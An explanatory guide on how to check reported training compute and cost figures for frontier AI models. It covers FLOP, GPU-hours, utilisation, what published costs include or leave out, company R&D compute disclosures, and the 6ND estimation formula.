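# How to check reported training compute and cost figures for frontier AI models

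## What training compute and cost figures measure

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers, journalists and analysts use compute and its cost to compare the effort behind different models, and some laws use compute to determine which developers have extra duties. Published cost figures range from half a million euros for one model to nearly ten billion dollars in three months for one company. Part of that gap is a real difference in scale, but much of the rest exists because the figures count different things.

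### How training proceeds

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

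The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model that Reflection developed with 501.3 billion parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Only 13.7 trillion tokens of distinct text were available. Reflection trained on much of its code and scientific material more than once, and every pass uses compute again. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token to only 8 of them. As a result, only 23.4 billion parameters, called the active parameters, are used for a given token. Compute depends on the number of active parameters, so a calculation from the total would be more than twenty times too high.

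Developers call this first large stage, on general data, pretraining. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, continued with two runs of 100 billion tokens each on selected material (midtraining), and added a short stage on long documents. Post-training began with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts.

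Developers divide training into stages differently. The Olmo team counts midtraining as part of pretraining when it breaks down its training time, while Reflection treats it as a separate stage. A figure for "pretraining" may or may not include midtraining.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilisation

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training runs need so many that people write the totals in powers of ten. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

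FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed in operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed, which makes the two easy to confuse. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a number format widely used for training. In one hour it can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). At that speed, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The guide also explains that comparisons can be off by a factor of two because chips can multiply and add in one combined step, which manufacturers count as two operations and some papers count as one.

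A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip most AI chips descend from.) A hundred chips used for ten hours and ten chips used for a hundred hours both come to a thousand GPU-hours. The unit measures how long the chips were in use, not how fast they were or how much computation they did.

GPU-hours make it easy to compare stages that ran on the same hardware. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Its main reinforcement learning run used roughly 10,500 chips of the same type for about four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout. Most of those chips generated the model's attempts at tasks, while a minority updated its parameters. The pretraining figure alone therefore leaves out the larger part of the chip time used to train Beam.

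Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It never reaches 100%, because a chip reaches its peak only when it multiplies large grids of numbers without a pause. The chip first has to fetch those numbers from memory, which has sped up more slowly than arithmetic. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) treats this mismatch as a main limit on performance. The thousands of chips sharing the work also have to exchange results, and they often sit idle during the exchange.

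Splitting a model's layers among groups of chips also leaves some chips idle. With eight groups in a row, the last group can't start until the first piece of work has passed through the other seven, and the first group runs out of work before the others. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting each batch into many small pieces, but even with 56 pieces, the chips are idle for (8 − 1) / (8 + 56 − 1), or about 11%, of the time.

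Failures during training also reduce how much useful work the chips do. Reflection measured 21% utilisation for Beam's pretraining when it was running smoothly, but the run restarted 103 times, and the chips' slow return to full speed after each restart lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into work that was kept in the final model. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of what the chips could in theory have done in that time.

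That is low. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the institute's methods, gives typical values of around 30 to 50% for large runs. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming above 40%. An outsider who knew only Beam's chips and dates, and assumed 40%, would have overestimated its pretraining compute by a factor of nearly three.

### Four kinds of figure

Headlines mix four kinds of figure: FLOP, GPU-hours, the dollar cost of one training run, and the dollar cost of a whole development programme. A hypothetical training run shows how the first three are related.

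Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters, all of them active, on 6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer rents chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 40% utilisation, which gives 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per hour. The run therefore takes one million GPU-hours, or about six weeks on a thousand chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $2 million.

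| The invented run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 1,000,000 | $2 million |
| Utilisation of 20% | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 2,000,000 | $4 million |
| Rent of $3 an hour | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 1,000,000 | $3 million |
| Chips twice as fast, at $3 an hour | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

The model and FLOP count are the same in every row, but the cost varies by a factor of more than two and a half because of differences in engineering and the rental market.

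Reports rarely give GPU-hours, cost and FLOP together, but *EngGPT2* (2026) does, for a model trained on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The full pipeline took about 250,000 GPU-hours, which the developers priced at €500,000 by assuming €2 an hour, and they calculated 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. That works out to an average utilisation of about 20%. A stage's share of the total depends on the unit. Post-training took 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only 0.6% of the FLOP, because it ran at under 10% utilisation.

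The cost of a whole development programme cannot be calculated from these figures. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer tries out designs, tunes settings and abandons runs that fail. If the invented developer had used nine million GPU-hours on this work, the final run would still have cost $2 million, but compute for the whole project would have cost $20 million, before salaries and data.

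Training the final models can account for a small share of a project's compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model. Training the final models took less than 4%, architecture design and the tuning of settings took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Moshi is only one research project, so these percentages may not apply to a frontier laboratory.

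Company-wide spending is broader still because it includes the cost of running finished models for customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of any one model. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D compute, which is the computation a company uses to develop models, including both experiments and final runs. Less than a third went to serving customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

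### Where figures come from and what depends on them

Developers' technical reports give the most detailed figures, though most disclose less than they seem to. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. All 41 described the stages of training, but only two met the criterion for compute used in the final run. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail on the method or which stage the number covered.

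Companies also release figures to investors. The $8.9 billion figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Such a filing is stronger evidence than an interview or a slide because executives risk legal liability for false statements in it, although the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for its accuracy. Investor presentations often contain projections. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI gave a compute target of $600 billion in February and a higher one five months later. These targets are plans, so records of past spending cannot confirm them yet.

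Other figures come from leaks. The newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made public OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show total costs of $34 billion, and that the *Financial Times* verified them.

When developers don't publish figures, outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI grades its confidence in its entries. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is graded speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. News stories tend to report such estimates without the range.

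Investors use these figures to judge how much money a company needs to stay competitive. In the debate over US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, some people cite a low training cost as a sign that the controls are not working. Their opponents answer that the developer must have had more chips than it admitted.

Compute figures also matter legally where a law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. Such rules have begun to shape what developers publish. *Thomson* (2026), the report on the Thomson models, gives a total of 4.60 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model. The developers calculated this by multiplying the number of chips, duration, peak speed and utilisation, a formula from the guidelines to the EU's AI Act. There is disagreement about what such a count should include. *Practical Principles for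 AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that it should cover all of a project's compute, because counting only end-to-end training would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

### False figures and misread figures

Checking a training compute or cost figure involves asking whether it is accurate for what it measures and whether someone is using it to describe something else.

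In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reported that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, and that this would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 1,024 chips running for 56 days use 1.38 million GPU-hours. If the cluster had actually contained 2,000 chips, the cost figure would be wrong and would need correcting.

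The $2.75 million figure needs no correction, but it is wrong to call it "the cost of Olmo 3". It covers the 56 days the team spent applying a recipe it had already worked out. It excludes the research behind that recipe, the later training of the improved version, Olmo 3.1, and the generation of synthetic training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating this data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer. That is more than three times the GPU-hours included in the $2.75 million, although the two totals are not directly comparable because the chips were different.

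Checking whether a figure is true means recomputing it from independent inputs, such as the model's size or the number of chips. Checking how people use it means reading the original sentence to see which stages, chips and dates the figure covers. DeepSeek's $5.6 million, probably the best-known published training cost, needs both checks.

Even a careful reader can misread a compute chart if its points count different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, plots several models against their training compute and explains in an appendix that the stages counted differ from model to model. One point covers a single late stage, and another leaves out all the pretraining before midtraining. Every point may be correct for the stages it counts, but someone who sees only the chart will compare the full training compute of some models with part of the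 training compute of others.

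## Finding out what a figure leaves out, and how large the omission is

The first step in checking a figure is to list everything it could include and mark each item as included, excluded or unstated. The table below splits the cost of developing a model into nine layers and marks each layer for two figures. One is the $2.75 million for Olmo 3, and the other is the $140.6 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported in its Hong Kong listing document as its 2024 cloud expenses for training.

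| Layer | What it covers | Olmo 3's $2.75 million | MiniMax's $140.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | The large run on general data behind the released model | Included | Included |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Failed and restarted runs | Crashes, abandoned runs and repeated work | Only within the 56 days | Probably included |
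| Ablations and scaling experiments | Tests of single design choices, and small runs that predict how a large one will behave | Excluded | Included |
| Earlier models | Models whose design, data or parameters the new one reuses | Excluded | Only work done in 2024 |
| Synthetic data generation | Running existing models to write training data | Excluded | Unstated |
| Data purchase | Licences, and payments to people who write or grade examples | Excluded | Excluded |
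| Staff | Salaries and share awards | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chips and buildings owned | The purchase price of hardware and data centres | Replaced by an assumed rent | Replaced by the rent paid |

Either figure could appear in a headline as a "training cost", but MiniMax's is much broader. It covers model training, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes for every model the company worked on that year.

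Synthetic data often has to be marked "unstated". Generating it is inference (running a finished model), even though the data is used for training. MiniMax books inference under cost of sales and training under research and development, and its descriptions of those headings don't mention generated data. Staff costs are easier to find because companies usually report them on a separate line. At MiniMax they made up 21% of R&D expenses in 2024.

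Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The rent already covers the chips and the buildings, so adding the price of the chips to a renter's bill would count the chips twice. The opposite error can occur when a developer owns its chips, because a figure for electricity and maintenance leaves out the hardware.

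### OpenAI's compute bill for 2024

Outsiders can estimate the missing layers for a frontier company by comparing its whole compute bill with the likely cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in 2024. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Because of the amortization, the 2024 accounts included only part of what OpenAI had spent on research. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, so it doubled the amount to $2 billion. The total was then $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion was R&D compute.

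Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the R&D compute spending. Most of that was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about 63,000 chips running for 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours, at a cost of roughly $390 million. The estimate ranges from $130 million with all three lowest values to $1.2 billion with all three highest.

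For the other models, Epoch AI started from training compute. It put GPT-4o between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The top of its range for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times the bottom.

Some of these inputs are weak. The investor documents contained a projection for the last quarter of the year, and the size of GPT-4.5's cluster comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate. The doubling of research compute is a guess. But if OpenAI had spread its research costs over one year, R&D compute would have been $4 billion and the final runs' share 12%. Over three years, the figures would have been $6 billion and 8%. Even the $1.2 billion at the top of the GPT-4.5 range is less than a quarter of the $5 billion estimate for R&D compute.

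A rough check based on the number of chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. At a constant growth rate, capacity would have averaged about 214,000 over the year. A run on 63,000 chips for 122 days would have used about 10% of that capacity, or about 13% of the part used for R&D if capacity was split the same way as spending. The dollar calculation gives 8% for GPT-4.5, which is close enough given how wide the ranges are, but both calculations rely on the same guess about the cluster.

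Epoch AI added OpenAI's "training" and "research" compute spending together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. A reader who saw only that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute could easily mistake this for the cost of training GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The $3 billion is about six times the estimated cost of the final training runs for all the released models.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

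Data from one company in one year is weak evidence. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to repeat the calculation and found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

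To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They assumed the models were trained on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. They therefore assumed a low utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. A final run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest rent, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest rent. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs to see how far the totals could vary.

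Reinforcement learning needs a separate utilisation assumption because most of the computation goes into generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. The article gives inconsistent ranges for it, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The same FLOP cost five times as much at 1% utilisation as at 5%, so the choice of range matters for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

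The spending and the models also have to come from matching periods. A company pays for a training run some months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu started the spending period one quarter before the release period. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

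The totals they quote don't quite fit these windows. They give $141 million for MiniMax, but MiniMax's own table lists that figure for calendar 2024. The company spent $103.1 million in the first nine months of 2024, which leaves $37.5 million for the last quarter. Adding the $142.4 million it spent in the first nine months of 2025 gives $180 million for the stated window. The 22.6% share seems to be based on this correct total. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million and made up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, which implies about $45 million for final runs. That is 25% of $180 million but 32% of $141 million.

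Z.ai's total has a similar problem. Denain and Wu give $216 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Yet the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's legal name, gives R&D expenses of 2,195 million yuan (about $305 million) for 2024. The $216 million may be another calendar-year figure. If it is, and half of it fell in the second half of 2024, the twelve-month total would be about $290 million.

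| Company | R&D compute as quoted | R&D compute for the stated window | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $180 million | 22.6% | $41 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Perhaps $290 million | 12.3% | $27–36 million |

If Denain and Wu divided the cost of Z.ai's final runs by $216 million when the true total was $290 million, the final runs' share would drop from 12.3% to about 9%. Z.ai's disclosed compute also covers only what it rented. The company's capital expenditure in 2024 was 462 million yuan (about $64 million), and the total leaves out any servers it bought with that money.

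MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low, because it excludes the video models' final runs but still counts their experiments in the total. At the top of the Hailuo range, the share would be around 40%, so final runs would still be a minority.

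These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and many jobs fail, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of FLOP. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites the same difference in utilisation but wrongly concludes that it would make development's share even larger in FLOP, when the share would be smaller.

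The remaining 77 to 90% includes experiments, but also synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies trained in full and never released. It would include a failed flagship model, however large its training run.

### What Ai2 measured

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) logged these shares for its own models, so it didn't have to estimate them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours, with 1.49 million going to the final runs of all the models and the other 82% to development. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate the Olmo team used for its own estimate, the final runs cost about $3 million and development about $13.7 million.

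| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Tuning on pairs of answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

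The correction depends strongly on which training stage a figure covers. Pretraining has the smallest multiplier because the final run is much larger than the tests that precede it. Midtraining has a larger one because the final run is short and Ai2 tried many data mixtures before settling on one. An appendix to a textbook published by Manning puts the compute for developing a post-training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the last few runs, and mentions thousands of experiments and evaluations for Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe. Olmo 3's post-training stages fall near the bottom of that range.

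The 82% figure leaves out the synthetic data, which was generated on a different kind of chip, so its GPU-hours can't be added to the rest. The carbon emissions can be added, because the calculation uses the same emission rate per unit of electricity for both kinds of chip. Generating the data caused an estimated 675 tonnes of emissions, and the final runs caused an estimated 647. Including the data lowers the final runs' share of total emissions from 19% to 16%.

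Ai2's development share appears to have grown since an earlier generation of models, but the size of the increase depends on the denominator. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured 459 megawatt-hours of electricity for 813 development runs and 913 megawatt-hours for final runs, so development used half as much electricity as final training, or a third of the total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* restates this as about half of the total and reports a rise from 50% to 82%. Measured in electricity, the share rose from 33% to 81%. Measured in GPU-hours, the earlier share was about 41%, since Morrison and colleagues counted 680,000 GPU-hours of development out of 1.65 million overall.

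They also listed six unreleased models, which Ai2 had trained for internal experiments, among the final runs. Counting those as development would raise development's share of electricity from 33% to 40%. The later paper also covers a longer pipeline, with reinforcement learning and several other stages that each needed their own experiments, so part of the increase comes from a change in what Ai2 was building.

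Ai2's 82% falls within the 77 to 90% that Denain and Wu's shares imply for the three companies, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* treats this as independent support. The methods do differ, but so does what they measured. Ai2 counted the hours behind one family of models, while Denain and Wu compared a year of company spending with the models that came out of it, so the close match is partly luck. It is safer to conclude that development usually costs several times as much as the final runs, and that the exact multiple is unknown for a model nobody has measured.

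### The compute behind individual ideas

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that many new techniques took little compute to discover, even if experiments as a whole take most of the compute. He catalogued 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute used to train every model for that paper.

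The experiments in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and require only a short test. Some of those tests still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used negligible FLOP but ran on hardware with a combined peak speed of about fifty H100s.

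Among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

These totals are small next to OpenAI's $5 billion, mainly because Barnett counted only the published experiments behind ideas that worked. He left out failed ideas, the earlier research that each paper built on, and most of the later tests of whether a technique still works in a much larger model. Those tests may be the most expensive of these omissions for a frontier developer, because a technique that helps a small model can fail in a large one, and the only way to be sure is to train a large model. Barnett also left out post-training and everything that closed laboratories don't publish. His totals are therefore a lower limit on the compute that researchers used. The discoveries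 could have required less, since researchers with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments.

### Which model should pay for an experiment

Many of a company's experiments aren't specific to one model. A test showing that one way of filtering data beats another is useful for every model the company trains afterwards. Counting all the experiments toward a single model, and so putting its "true cost" at five or ten times the cost of its final run, would therefore overstate what that model cost.

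Olmo 3 shows how much a figure depends on what it includes. Its 32-billion-parameter base model underlies both a reasoning variant, Think, and a variant that answers directly, Instruct. The GPU-hours for Think could be any of the following.

| What is charged to Olmo 3 32B Think | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Its own post-training | 97,000 |
| The above and the whole shared base model | 1.22 million |
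| The above and a proportional share of development | 6.8 million |
| Its own post-training, the base model and all development | 8.1 million |

Each row is correct for some purpose. The first is for a developer who already has the base model and the recipe and wants to know what one more variant would require. The second is closest to what most published training costs cover. The last is something like what a team starting with nothing might need, though if it wanted only this model it would presumably skip some of the experiments. The rows can't simply be added across models, because if the figures for Think and Instruct both include the whole base, its 1.12 million GPU-hours are counted twice.

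Even the development hours can't be attributed to Olmo 3 alone, because Ai2 used the same recipe for Olmo 3.1 and publishes its methods for anyone to use. Ai2 argues that sharing exploratory work spreads its value over many later models and saves other laboratories from repeating expensive experiments. OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts, which implies that it expects the research to still be useful later.

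Company-wide shares also have a timing problem. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, so much of its 2024 research spending was for models that came out later. Some of the experiments behind GPT-4.5 took place in 2023, when the budget was much smaller. If R&D compute grew at the same rate, it was about $1.7 billion in 2023. Comparing the final runs with the 2023 R&D budget would give a share of 29% instead of 10%. Denain and Wu's shift of one quarter corrects for the delay between a training run and a release, but not for the longer delay between an experiment and the model that uses the result.

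The shares are good evidence that companies use most of their R&D compute outside final runs, but they are a poor guide to the full cost of any particular model. There is no sound basis for multiplying a published training cost by ten to get the "real" one.

### Why a follower can pay less

A company that follows a leader can skip some of the search for techniques that work. It can read the leader's publications, hear rumours about what worked, study the leader's model, or train on text from that model (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also helps, because the follower can stop spreading its effort over alternatives. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 techniques that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and even that probably overstates its share, since developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the company's own earlier research, and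 no developer's figure would include the research that others did for the remaining 12 techniques.

Waiting also makes the final run cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data make models of a given capability about three times cheaper to develop each year, and Barnett cites a figure that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on R&D compute for a new model, including $100 million for the final run. A year later, a follower could match that run for about $26 million. If the follower spent 80% of its compute budget on development, its whole project would cost about $130 million, roughly an eighth of the leader's. A headline comparing the follower's $26 million with the leader's $1 billion would show a nearly fortyfold difference, but most of that comes from comparing one company's final run with another's entire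 project.

If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this, and Denain and Wu note Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its final-run share is close to OpenAI's. Ai2 is well behind the frontier and has access to everything other open developers publish, but it still spent 82% of its GPU-hours on development.

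The share is a weak test because a follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader on both experiments and its final run has the same share. The savings would show up in the absolute amounts, which were $5 billion at OpenAI and $180 million at MiniMax. Some of that gap surely reflects borrowed knowledge, but OpenAI was also training larger models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Company spending since 2024

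The totals have grown quickly since OpenAI's $5 billion. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which summarises the *Financial Times*'s report on the company's audited accounts. The $19 billion includes staff costs, so it measures something different from the $5 billion. Second-hand summaries can also blur what a number covers. The Energy Mag describes a further $6 billion or so as sales and marketing, while according to TechCentral.ie (2026) the same amount also covers general operating expenses.

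Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for compute alone in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at around $17 billion. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, so R&D compute would have been about $8 billion. None of these sums separates experiments from final runs, and the 10% share from 2024 may no longer hold.

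Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Those reports relied on projections made near the end of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the two 2025 figures combined.

The Chinese companies remain far smaller. MiniMax's cloud expenses for training rose 38% from the first nine months of 2024 to the same period of 2025. Z.ai's R&D expenses, including staff, were 2,131 million yuan (roughly $300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. That was 34% more than a year earlier.

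## Calculating compute from the model's size or from the chips used

Most estimates of training compute come from one of two formulas. The architecture-based method multiplies the size of a model by the amount of text it processed, while the hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they reached. The two methods use mostly different inputs, so anyone who has both sets can use one method to check the other.

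### Deriving the architecture-based formula

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers. The chip multiplies every parameter in the layer by one of those numbers and adds the product to a running total, so each parameter takes two operations. A layer with 4 inputs and 3 outputs, for example, has 12 parameters and needs 24 operations per token. For a model with N parameters, running one token through all the layers (the forward pass) takes about 2N FLOP.

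Training also requires a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. In each layer the chip makes two calculations, each about as large as that layer's share of the forward pass. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the software can adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs that result for its own calculation. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations.

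Training on one token takes 6N operations, and training on D tokens takes:

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

The formula leaves out the operations that update the parameters, which are negligible because the update happens only once per batch. A large model may process 16 million tokens in a batch, so the forward and backward passes perform about 96 million operations per parameter before each update, and the update adds only a few dozen.

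Researchers differ on which parameters to count in N. A model has a table, called the embedding, that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a token in this table requires no arithmetic, but turning the model's final result into probabilities requires multiplying it by a table of the same size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left the embedding parameters out of N, whereas other work includes them, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains.

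Leaving the token embedding table out of the parameter count makes little difference for a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and represents each with 16,384 numbers, so the table has 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. The error can be much larger for small models. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the narrower count is 8% too low for a model with 902 million parameters and 94% too low for one with 5 million. This can distort research that uses small models to predict how large ones will behave. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent that describes how models improve with compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula for compute.

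The parameter count in a model's name can also mislead, because developers round it. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of Tri-7B, which processed 2 trillion tokens, as 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Seven billion parameters would give only 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the actual count must be closer to 7.75 billion.

### Where 6ND goes wrong

The largest errors come from using the total number of parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. *UberWeb* reports that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and more than the same formula gives for Llama 3.1 405B.

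D counts repeated text each time the model trains on it, so Epoch AI multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes. Counting only the distinct tokens would make an estimate for Beam 42% too low. Developers may also train on only part of the dataset they prepared. *Limite 1B* reports 346 billion prepared tokens but only 236 billion used in pretraining, so using the first figure would make the estimate 47% too high. When a report gives the number of training steps and the batch size, multiplying them is a good check on D. For Limite, 449,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens come to 235 billion.

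#### Long texts

To process a token, a model compares it with the tokens before it, an operation called attention. This work grows with the length of the text and uses no parameters, so 6ND leaves it out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts the extra cost in the forward pass at 2 × layers × text length × width for each token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token. For a standard design, this increases the total by roughly:

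text length / (12 × width)

In Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the compute with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% with texts of 131,072 tokens. A narrower model reaches the same percentages with shorter texts.

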